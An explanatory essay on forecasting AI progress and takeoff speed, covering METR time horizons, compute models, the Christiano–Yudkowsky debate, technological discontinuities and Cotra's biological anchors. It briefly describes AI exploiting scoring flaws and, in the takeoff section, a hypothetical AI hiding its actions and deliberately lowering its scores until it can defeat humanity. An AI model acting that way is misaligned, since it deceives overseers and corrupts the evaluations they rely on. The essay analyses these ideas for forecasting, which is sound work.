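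Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth follows a sigmoid, or S-curve. They fitted one to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025, and its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

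The comparison favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. On the first measure, a ten-minute error counts the same for GPT-5 as for GPT-4, whose horizon was four minutes, so the latest models largely determine which curve fits better. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

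Their simple sigmoid also makes a prediction that has since failed. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection date, so its horizon of about three hours on METR's current tasks should be at least half the ceiling. That puts the ceiling at no more than about six hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published an estimate for Opus 4.6 with a central value twice that high. The lower end of the confidence interval was just under six hours, but Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours or more makes such a low ceiling very hard to defend.

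METR objects more generally to fitting a sigmoid before growth has visibly slowed, because the early part of the curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that growth has no ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which an AI's horizon is the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. They estimate that growth in basic ability began to slow in November 2024, just after reasoning models arrived, and that growth in the reasoning boost would begin to slow in June 2026. They also prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids can rise roughly exponentially for a long time, then flatten after the last one.

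On this account, extending the trend means assuming that researchers will keep making breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning models. They may well do so, since such breakthroughs have been common over the past decade. But the breakthroughs can stop without the curve flattening first. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible but say they aren't offering a rigorous forecast.

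### How much of the growth comes from compute?

One way to choose between these shapes is to forecast what drives the curve. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the time horizon depends on effective training compute. Their model implies:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Growth here means the yearly change in a quantity's logarithm, and γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute quadruples every year, it accounts for about 53% of the growth in horizons, and better algorithms account for the other 47%.

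But this split understates the role of compute in their model. They assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that the available compute limits the pace of this work. Slower growth in compute would therefore slow algorithmic progress too. If total research compute doubles every year instead of quadrupling, its growth rate halves on a logarithmic scale, and so does the growth rate of the horizon. The horizon's doubling time then rises from 196 days to 392, and the climb from 12 hours to a working month takes about four years instead of two.

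Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implied. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

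These dates already need revising, because Whitfill's team started from the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025. If the time horizon instead doubles every 131 days, AI would pass a one-month horizon in 2027, before the projected slowdown. The slowdown would then affect only longer horizons, though those would still matter for a takeoff.

The evidence for the model is limited. Compute and time horizons both grew exponentially over the same years, but so did many other things, so the shared trend doesn't show that one caused the other. For a better test, Whitfill's team compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stayed nearly constant. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude. The rise slowed somewhat at the highest levels of compute, though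 less after an adjustment for how efficiently Meta and Alibaba had divided compute between model size and data. Whitfill's team inferred most of these horizons from other benchmarks and doesn't consider the result decisive.

The model's most important assumption is that researchers are never the bottleneck. This rules out a software intelligence explosion, because in the model, adding a million AI researchers would achieve nothing without more compute for their experiments. When Whitfill and colleagues allow labour to contribute, growth in the research workforce can offset part of a compute slowdown. Their forecast is therefore useful for estimating what happens without an explosion, but not for judging whether one will occur.

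### Benchmark tasks and real work

We could forecast METR's time horizon perfectly and still not know what an AI with that horizon can do at work. METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored, while most jobs depend on context, other people and results that are hard to grade. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire, and an employee who knows the project would often be much faster. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that mistakes carry a penalty in few of the tasks and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

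That goes too far, because growth has been similar on quite different tasks. METR found exponential trends in other fields, though the absolute time horizons differed. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the horizon has doubled about every five months and is nearly four times as long as METR's. One weakness is that *WeirdML Time Horizons* relies on language models to estimate how long people would take.

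If AI's time horizons grow at similar rates across fields and differ only in level, the gap between fields gives a rough estimate of takeoff speed. Suppose AI's horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software, and both double every 131 days. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, so the lagging field reaches any given horizon 2.4 years after software does. The lag is 1.6 years if horizons double every 89 days, and 3.6 years if they double every 196 days. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so lags of this size are realistic. The estimate fails if the lagging field also improves more slowly, which could happen where reinforcement learning lacks a reliable score.

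AI agents' time horizons can be much longer on benchmark tasks than on real work, even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, its agents succeeded on 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably no more than about three hours, although Mythos had reached at least 16 hours on METR's tasks in the spring.

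The gap is wider at higher reliability. Mythos had an 80% horizon of about four hours on METR's tasks. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Projections based on the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than those projections did.

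OpenAI's other figures suggest faster progress. In March, its agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they succeeded on 35% of tasks twice as long, so their horizon at 23% reliability had more than doubled in seven months. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. Naam's evidence is much stronger on the current level of real-world ability than on its growth rate.

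Many uses of AI need far more than 80% reliability. With the formula and slope used earlier, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, in which case they would grow at the same rate but reach any given length later.

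Cheating adds further uncertainty, because an AI sometimes exploits a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, and then several people review them and correct the scores. Since the suite has few long tasks, a small number of these decisions could noticeably change a leading model's horizon.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addresses some of these problems and evaluates public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But a trend based on programming tasks would not have revealed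 two failures. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How have past extrapolations fared?

The record is short, and recent benchmark forecasts that missed have mostly been too low. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 in case progress had accelerated, and gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she judged her forecasts for software much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, which would grow to 39 hours by the end of December even at the old rate of 196 days per doubling.

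A forecast of how well models perform without reasoning went out of date even faster. *Think Fast*, a test suite, used data up to April 2026 to predict the time horizon of models that must answer without writing out intermediate steps. Its median forecast was that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, put the horizon of OpenAI's September 2026 model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough because Astra had nearly exhausted the suite's tasks, but even the bottom of the wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

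*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is harder to judge because it combines many predictions. It described AI that automates AI research and reaches superintelligence within a few years. Naam finds that the real research tasks AI can handle are less than a hundredth as long as the scenario predicted, though he notes that *AI 2027* expected some gap between benchmarks and real work. thezvi looks at how much AI is speeding up AI research, and considers events several months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right if AI fails at many long tasks but is still a very useful assistant.

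None of these cases tests a forecast of takeoff, because they cover only months or a few years of progress, during which people still directed the research. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure how well calibrated its methods are, and that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Ho's team has made one of the longer-range predictions that can be checked. Their trend, extended to October 2028, gives a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even assuming the trend stays straight, the interval spans more than a factor of ten.

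## Does smooth progress imply a gradual takeoff?

Measured AI capability has risen fairly smoothly, apart from a speed-up around 2024. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about what such smoothness implies for takeoff. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky replied section by section in 2021, and the two then argued at length in the messages that make up *Yudkowsky and Christiano*. Both think AI will eventually improve extremely fast, but they disagree about whether weaker AI will already have transformed the world by then.

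### Christiano's case: weaker versions come first and pay well

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the best one, so somebody builds it first. He adds that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world and have almost as much effect on economic growth and military power.

He supports this with an argument about investors. Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, raising $5 billion for an AI that could only transform the world would almost certainly have been worthwhile, because its owner would have made enormous profits in those six months. A sudden leap from weak AI to overwhelming AI would mean that everyone had missed this obvious opportunity to profit.

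The argument is weaker where few people are competing. In their 2021 exchange, Christiano says things are easier to improve when people haven't yet spent much money on them. He would therefore expect fast progress at Go when the work passes from a single programmer to a large team at the AI company DeepMind. He doesn't expect AGI to arrive that way, because he thinks the industry will have invested trillions of dollars in research by then.

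Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. Eventually, AI doubles the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three, so progress still becomes extremely fast, but it starts from a pace that people can observe. When AI overtakes human researchers, its contribution is about as large as theirs, and Christiano expects it to take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact.

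Christiano allows for exceptions. For example, he thinks a very sudden takeoff would be likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate by the blogger Scott Alexander.

### Yudkowsky's case: precursors may have little impact

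Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful AI will have precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology will have even 10% of the impact. To have an impact, better technology has to produce better thinking, and that thinking has to produce effects in the world. Either step can be uneven while the technology improves smoothly.

His examples in the exchange include AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which added little to existing AI methods but broke the trend in Go performance. He also points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. (Another of his main examples, the gap between chimpanzees and humans, depends on what evolution was selecting for.)

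Some of the thresholds he describes lie outside the AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval and distribution take months. A self-driving car is no use to a customer until regulators allow it on the road. AI could therefore improve for years without much economic effect, until it could get around such obstacles by itself.

Concealment could produce another threshold. An AI that can hide only 95% of its actions from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide all of them. Its behaviour could then change abruptly, even though its skill at hiding grew gradually. Alexander's summary gives the example of an AI whose IQ doubles every six months. It has reached 200 and believes it needs 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity, so its best plan is to wait a year and pretend to be less intelligent than it is. The measured capability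 curve would then be wrong, because the AI would be deliberately lowering its scores.

Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone could collect the six months of profits. He expects the most advanced research prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale, and thinks their developers may keep quiet about a system that would attract attention without solving their problems.

Yudkowsky's point about regulation is persuasive for medicine, transport and much of the rest of the economy, but much less so for AI research, where a company can use a new model on its own work without waiting for outside approval. Since he expects self-improvement to drive a fast takeoff, weaker AI should have a visible effect inside AI companies first. This makes a gradual acceleration of AI research more plausible than Christiano's four-year doubling of world output.

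### Chain reactions and first flights

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron in a reactor produces an average of k neutrons in the next generation. If k is 0.999, a million neutrons fall to about 45 after 10,000 generations. If k is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. AI research might have a similar threshold if each improvement made by AI led to k further improvements of the same size.

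But the effects of a chain reaction grow before it reaches its threshold. When k is below 1, a single neutron produces a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting itself. The total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The reciprocal of this total, plotted against k, is a straight line that falls to zero at the threshold, so an observer could use it to predict when the reaction would sustain itself. In AI research, the equivalent warning would be that each human discovery led to more progress than the last, as AI extended it further.

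Crossing the threshold doesn't determine the speed of growth either. With k at 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations, which is 0.7 seconds if a generation lasts a thousandth of a second and 58 years if it is a month of AI research. Yudkowsky's comparison is a good reason to expect a qualitative change at the threshold, but a fast takeoff also requires short generations or a k well above 1.

Nuclear weapons are a better example for his side. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They relied on a newly discovered physical process and needed a critical mass of material, and by the time physicists realised they were possible, they were already worth a huge investment. AI companies, by contrast,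 have been investing in and selling weaker systems for years.

Yudkowsky's other example is the Wright brothers, whose earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Powered flight went suddenly from impossible to possible, but the first planes flew only a few hundred feet and had little practical use. Christiano argues that the important question is whether the first working version of a technology arrives before or after the point where it would be a very big deal, and he thinks it usually arrives somewhat before. The Wrights' plane fits that pattern, but the atomic bomb was a very big deal as soon as it worked.

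Aviation did later produce a large jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings, which shows how a threshold can turn steady progress into a sudden change. The Wrights' plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if the plane had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But planes needed a range of about 1,600 miles to cross, and by the time they had it, in 1919, they had also become much faster. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the record liner.

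Intercontinental missiles produced a similar jump in 1957. An unpowered projectile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so the first missile to do it had to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that an observer who followed rocket speeds could have predicted this. An observer who followed only the record for crossing the Atlantic could not have, because rockets didn't appear on it until they could make the whole trip. To anticipate a jump in AI's usefulness, a forecaster therefore has to identify the ability that limits that usefulness and track it.

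### How often does technology jump?

Christiano also argues from history, in which he thinks jumps are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is a systematic attempt to check this. Its researchers looked for technologies that might have jumped, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs.

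For each trend, they estimated the earlier rate of progress and calculated how many years ahead of schedule each new record came. They counted jumps of at least 10 years, classified those of at least 100 years as large, and classified a jump as robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

| | Jumps found | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
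| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 100 years or more, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps, since a single event can affect several trends. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of its progress, so they are rarer when measured by time than by progress. If AI makes a great deal of progress in a few years, the historical rate per year will understate the risk of a jump.

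AI Impacts found a large and robust jump in 32% of its trends, but it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Nuño Sempere looked at a broader set of 50 technologies in *a prior for technological discontinuities* and judged that 12 had a big discontinuity. He guessed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 4 in 50, or 8%. That figure counts a jump at any point in a technology's history, so the chance of one close to human-level AI, where it would matter most for takeoff, should be lower unless something about that level makes jumps more likely.

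Grace also found that jumps were more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to the purpose of the activity. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. One example is the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile. It carried a small payload and could hit only targets the size of a city. This supports Christiano, who expects smooth progress mainly in the things people are trying to improve. Grace leaves open whether more effort makes a trend smoother.

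Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition from 2010 to 2012, had a jump of ten years or more. But this test is too easy to pass in a fast-moving field. If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, a ten-year jump would multiply it by about 250 million. A one-year jump would multiply it by seven. AI Impacts' method would not count that jump, though it could matter enormously.

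A lasting change in the rate of progress would also be enough for a takeoff, even without a jump. Grace found sharp changes of this kind in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of them at least one coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. She describes the link between jumps and faster growth as a quick observation that needs checking, but it weakens the historical argument for a gradual takeoff, because technologies that mostly avoid jumps can still start improving much faster.

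### The choice of axis

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what the chart measures. The same event can be a huge jump on one measure and unremarkable on another:

| Event | One measure | Another measure |
|---|---|---|
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | About 400 years ahead, if ship size was growing exponentially | 11 to 13 years ahead, if growth was already accelerating along a hyperbola |
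| First transatlantic telegraph | 2,085 years ahead for a short message | Slower than a ship for messages over about 1,400 words |
| Nuclear weapons | About 7,000 years ahead in energy per unit of weight | No clear jump in explosive power per dollar |

This is a serious problem for AI because capability has no natural unit. When Christiano proposed comparing AI's progress from year to year, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis would be.

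A change of scale can turn any steadily increasing curve into a straight line. One way is to replace each score with the date when the best AI first reached it, so that the new scores rise by exactly one unit a year. Squaring them gives a curve that steepens, and taking logarithms gives one that flattens. All these charts put the AI systems in the same order, so all of them are consistent with the data. Continuous rescaling can't remove a real gap between two scores, but a suitable scale can make it look as small as you like.

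A smooth curve on an arbitrary scale therefore shows only that AI passed through the levels in between, not that equal steps on the chart have equal effects. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, its developers publish a minor paper. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The two steps are the same height on a logarithmic axis, but the share of people the AI can outscore stays at practically zero during the first and goes from about 1% to practically 100% during the second.

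A scale is useful for forecasting takeoff only if it is connected to something people care about and the forecaster chooses it in advance. A scale picked afterwards because it makes history look smooth isn't evidence that progress is naturally smooth. In the exchange, Christiano suggested measuring how quickly the compute needed for a fixed task falls, or how quickly results, or even revenue, improve when investment stays the same. Yudkowsky thought the first would be interesting to measure but saw no obvious connection to anything important.

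Revenue has a clearer meaning than most benchmark scores, but it depends on prices, competition and regulation. The best scale for takeoff is probably the one in Christiano's argument about self-improvement, which is how much faster AI makes the whole process of AI research. A doubling on that scale has a direct meaning, since it halves the time to the next advance of a given size. But researchers would have to estimate it from the output of entire organisations, which is much harder than scoring a test.

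### When steady improvement crosses a threshold

Smooth progress on one scale can look sudden on another, as in the earlier example of a job with a hundred steps that must all be right. Suppose the AI's mistakes are independent, it gets each step right 90% of the time at first, and its error rate then halves every six months.

| Time | Steps it gets right | 100-step tasks it completes |
|---|---|---|
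| Start | 90% | 0.003% |
| 6 months | 95% | 0.6% |
| 1 year | 97.5% | 8% |
| 18 months | 98.75% | 28% |
| 2 years | 99.4% | 53% |
| 2½ years | 99.7% | 73% |
| 3 years | 99.8% | 86% |
| 3 years 4 months | 99.9% | 90% |

In the first year, reliability per step rises by 7.5 percentage points, but the AI still fails more than nine tasks in ten. Over the next eighteen months, reliability rises by only about two points, but the share of tasks the AI completes rises from 8% to 73%. An employer who tried the AI after a year and again eighteen months later might reasonably think there had been a breakthrough.

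This supports Yudkowsky's claim that smooth technical progress can have an uneven effect, but the transition still takes time. For any long task of this kind, going from 10% success to 90% takes about 4.4 halvings of the error rate. How long that takes depends on how fast the underlying ability improves. It takes a little over two years if the error rate halves every six months, and about four and a half months if it halves every month.

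The economy also contains tasks of many lengths. With errors halving every six months, the AI becomes about as good at a 50-step task six months before it reaches that level on a 100-step one. It takes another 20 months to reach that level on a 1,000-step task. Sudden improvements on many different tasks, each at a different time, can add up to a gradual increase in total usefulness. People can also split long tasks into shorter pieces. When the AI gets 95% of steps right, it almost never finishes 100 steps in a row, but it completes about 60% of ten-step pieces. If checking each piece takes little effort, a company can benefit years before the AI can work alone, much as Christiano expects.

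This averaging helps less if one threshold matters far more than the others. An AI that can do nearly all of AI research may still have to wait for people at one slow step, and automating that step could speed up everything else. The ability to take control by force could matter more than all the abilities an AI had gained before. Christiano's strongest arguments are about total usefulness, while Yudkowsky is mostly worried about particular abilities whose effects don't average out.

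### What events since 2021 have tested

Christiano predicted that AI would pass gradually through the human range on many tasks. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and eventually ones that greatly sped up programming. His prediction has held up well so far. METR's time horizons rose from seconds for GPT-3.5 to hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with many useful systems in between.

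Christiano also expected investment to grow enormously before a takeoff. El Louadi's spending figures fit this, since they imply nearly fivefold growth from 2020 to 2025. Christiano's estimate for 2021, about $10 billion, was far lower than El Louadi's figures, apparently because he used a narrower definition. The growth in El Louadi's figures is therefore better evidence for Christiano's prediction than the amounts are.

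Yudkowsky's predictions are harder to judge. In the exchange, he thought OpenAI's coding model Codex had appeared at a surprisingly high level, and he expected "various jumps in its capability over the years" and some imitators. Neither man said how large a jump would have to be to count. Opus 4.6 had about four times the time horizon of GPT-5, released six months earlier. That increase could be one of Yudkowsky's jumps or, on Christiano's view, two doublings on a fast trend.

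Yudkowsky also accepted that AI able to write simple games and solve protein folding would come before AI that could improve itself explosively. His more confident predictions were about what happens after that. Smooth progress in coding favours Christiano's view only as far as it was less likely under Yudkowsky's. Suppose such progress had a 90% chance under a gradual view and a 60% chance under a threshold view. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now put 60% on the gradual one. If the chance had been 90% under both, the evidence shouldn't change anyone's mind.

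The central predictions remain untested. World output has not doubled in four years, let alone in one, and no AI has improved itself to superintelligence. If world output doubled in four years before any AI did that, it would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky, who expects growth to stay ordinary until then. But ordinary growth in the meantime would do little to confirm his view in advance, because Christiano would also expect it if powerful AI were still many years away.

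## What are biological anchors, and how did their forecasts fare?

Capability curves show how fast AI is improving, but forecasting a date for human-level AI also requires a threshold. Biological anchors are one way to set it. They are estimates of the compute needed for advanced AI, based on the brain, a human lifetime or evolution.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used this approach in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. As Yudkowsky recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Moravec studied the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, and estimated from it that a whole brain performs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. He extended the trend in computing power, found that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and gave that as his date for human-level AI. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to his forecast, but human-level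 AI did not follow.

Moravec did not account for training. A computer fast enough to run a brain-like program may be far too slow to produce that program by machine learning. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay, Scott Alexander points out that training GPT-3 on a medium-sized computer that can run it would take tens or hundreds of years.

### From a brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 methods, then forecast when somebody could afford that much. TAI is AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, where Davidson later built on it.

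Cotra started with the brain's computing speed, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated at between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. A middle value of 10<sup>15</sup> follows if the brain has about 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to about one FLOP. She multiplied this by ten because she expected AI designs to be somewhat less efficient than the brain. She therefore assumed that an AI would use 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.

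Cotra then estimated the number of parameters by assuming roughly the same ratio of computation to parameters as in existing neural networks. This gave about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, which is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the number of parameters in GPT-3.

A bigger model needs more training examples, and the examples may also have to be longer. Cotra called the relevant length the effective horizon, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Alexander's illustration is that a slot machine gives its verdict in a second, while starting a company might take ten years. Her formula was:

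training compute = F × H × K × P<sup>α</sup>

F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds and P is the number of parameters. K × P<sup>α</sup> is the number of examples, where K and α are constants estimated from existing machine learning. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

Cotra's median estimate for horizons of around 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds, was 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, which corresponds to roughly 10<sup>14</sup> examples (10<sup>16</sup> × 3.2 × 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>14</sup>). But she thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore split the estimate into three anchors and added three more that used biology differently.

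| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, examples of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP | 10% |
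| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples typically about a year long | 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor treats childhood and early adulthood as a training run. Thirty-two years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in that time. Because AI learns much less efficiently than people, Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. A person would need about a hundred lifetimes to read the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 was trained on.

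Even the higher figure left a substantial chance that companies could already have afforded transformative AI in 2020. Cotra thought that if they could, somebody would have built it. She therefore ruled out any requirement below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about what DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft program AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of requirements up to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. These changes raised the lifetime anchor's median to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

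For the evolution anchor, Cotra reasoned that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, which performs around 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second. With 10<sup>21</sup> such animals alive at once for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, the total is 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. She thought people could probably succeed with less computation, because the populations in natural selection were needlessly large and the signals about which animals were fitter were very noisy.

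The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched through compact sets of instructions for growing brains, rather than through all possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, which makes the search far smaller. Cotra was sceptical because, by the same logic, it would have cost about $2 million in 2020 to train a model that could learn new games as a mouse-sized brain might, and nobody had made one.

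The three anchors with the lowest compute estimates have a combined weight of 35%, and adding half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%. The mixture's median is therefore close to the medium-horizon estimate, around 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP. The more unusual anchors make the forecast much wider but barely change its median.

### When could somebody afford it?

In 2020, a dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so a training run of 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP would have cost 300 quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to bring the price within reach, which Alexander and Epoch AI both describe:

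- Spending on the largest training run would rise from about $1 million for AlphaStar to $1 billion in 2025. It would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's annual output.
- The price of a FLOP would halve every two and a half years, and level off after a millionfold improvement.
- Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

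These assumptions make the medium-horizon run affordable by about 2045. Hardware prices have halved ten times by then, so a dollar buys 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Spending has reached its ceiling, which is around $400 billion if output grows 3% a year, so the developer can buy 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. If better algorithms have also halved the compute required ten times, the run needs 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP instead of 3 × 10<sup>34</sup>, which is just within budget.

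Cotra's full model used a probability distribution for each anchor. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The median is later than 2045 partly because Cotra put a quarter of the weight on anchors that need thousands of times more compute, and another 10% on no anchor being high enough. She also published conservative and aggressive versions. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% in the conservative version, 18% in her best guess and 45% in the aggressive one.

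### What went wrong

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can check the forecast's date yet. Researchers can check its inputs, though, and one of them was far off.

Alexander's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with seeing that AI would keep improving as developers used more compute, and that they would spend enormous sums on it. But he thinks a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, since most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 by 2022.

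His explanation comes from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's 2023 extension of the model. Most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's original. Crox compared the assumed growth rates with Epoch AI's estimates, which used data from 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years. Cotra and Davidson had been fairly close on spending and hardware prices. They made a smaller mistake by ignoring the trend towards longer training runs, and a big one by putting algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 200%.

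A 200% improvement means efficiency triples every year. Physical compute also grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, including gains from better algorithms. This single rate simplifies Cotra's forecast, which had very fast growth until 2025 and slower growth afterwards, but it is good enough to show how much the growth rate matters.

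Suppose transformative AI needs 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods, and the largest training run in 2020 used 10<sup>23</sup>. The gap is 13 orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6-fold a year covers 0.56 of an order of magnitude annually, so the gap takes about 23 years to close. Growth of 10.7-fold covers 1.03 a year, and the gap closes in about 13. The same calculation for Cotra's anchors gives:

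| Anchor | Years from 2020 at 3.6-fold growth | Years from 2020 at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 9 | 5 |
| Short horizon | 14 | 8 |
| Genome | 19 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 21 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 27 | 15 |
| Evolution | 32 | 17 |

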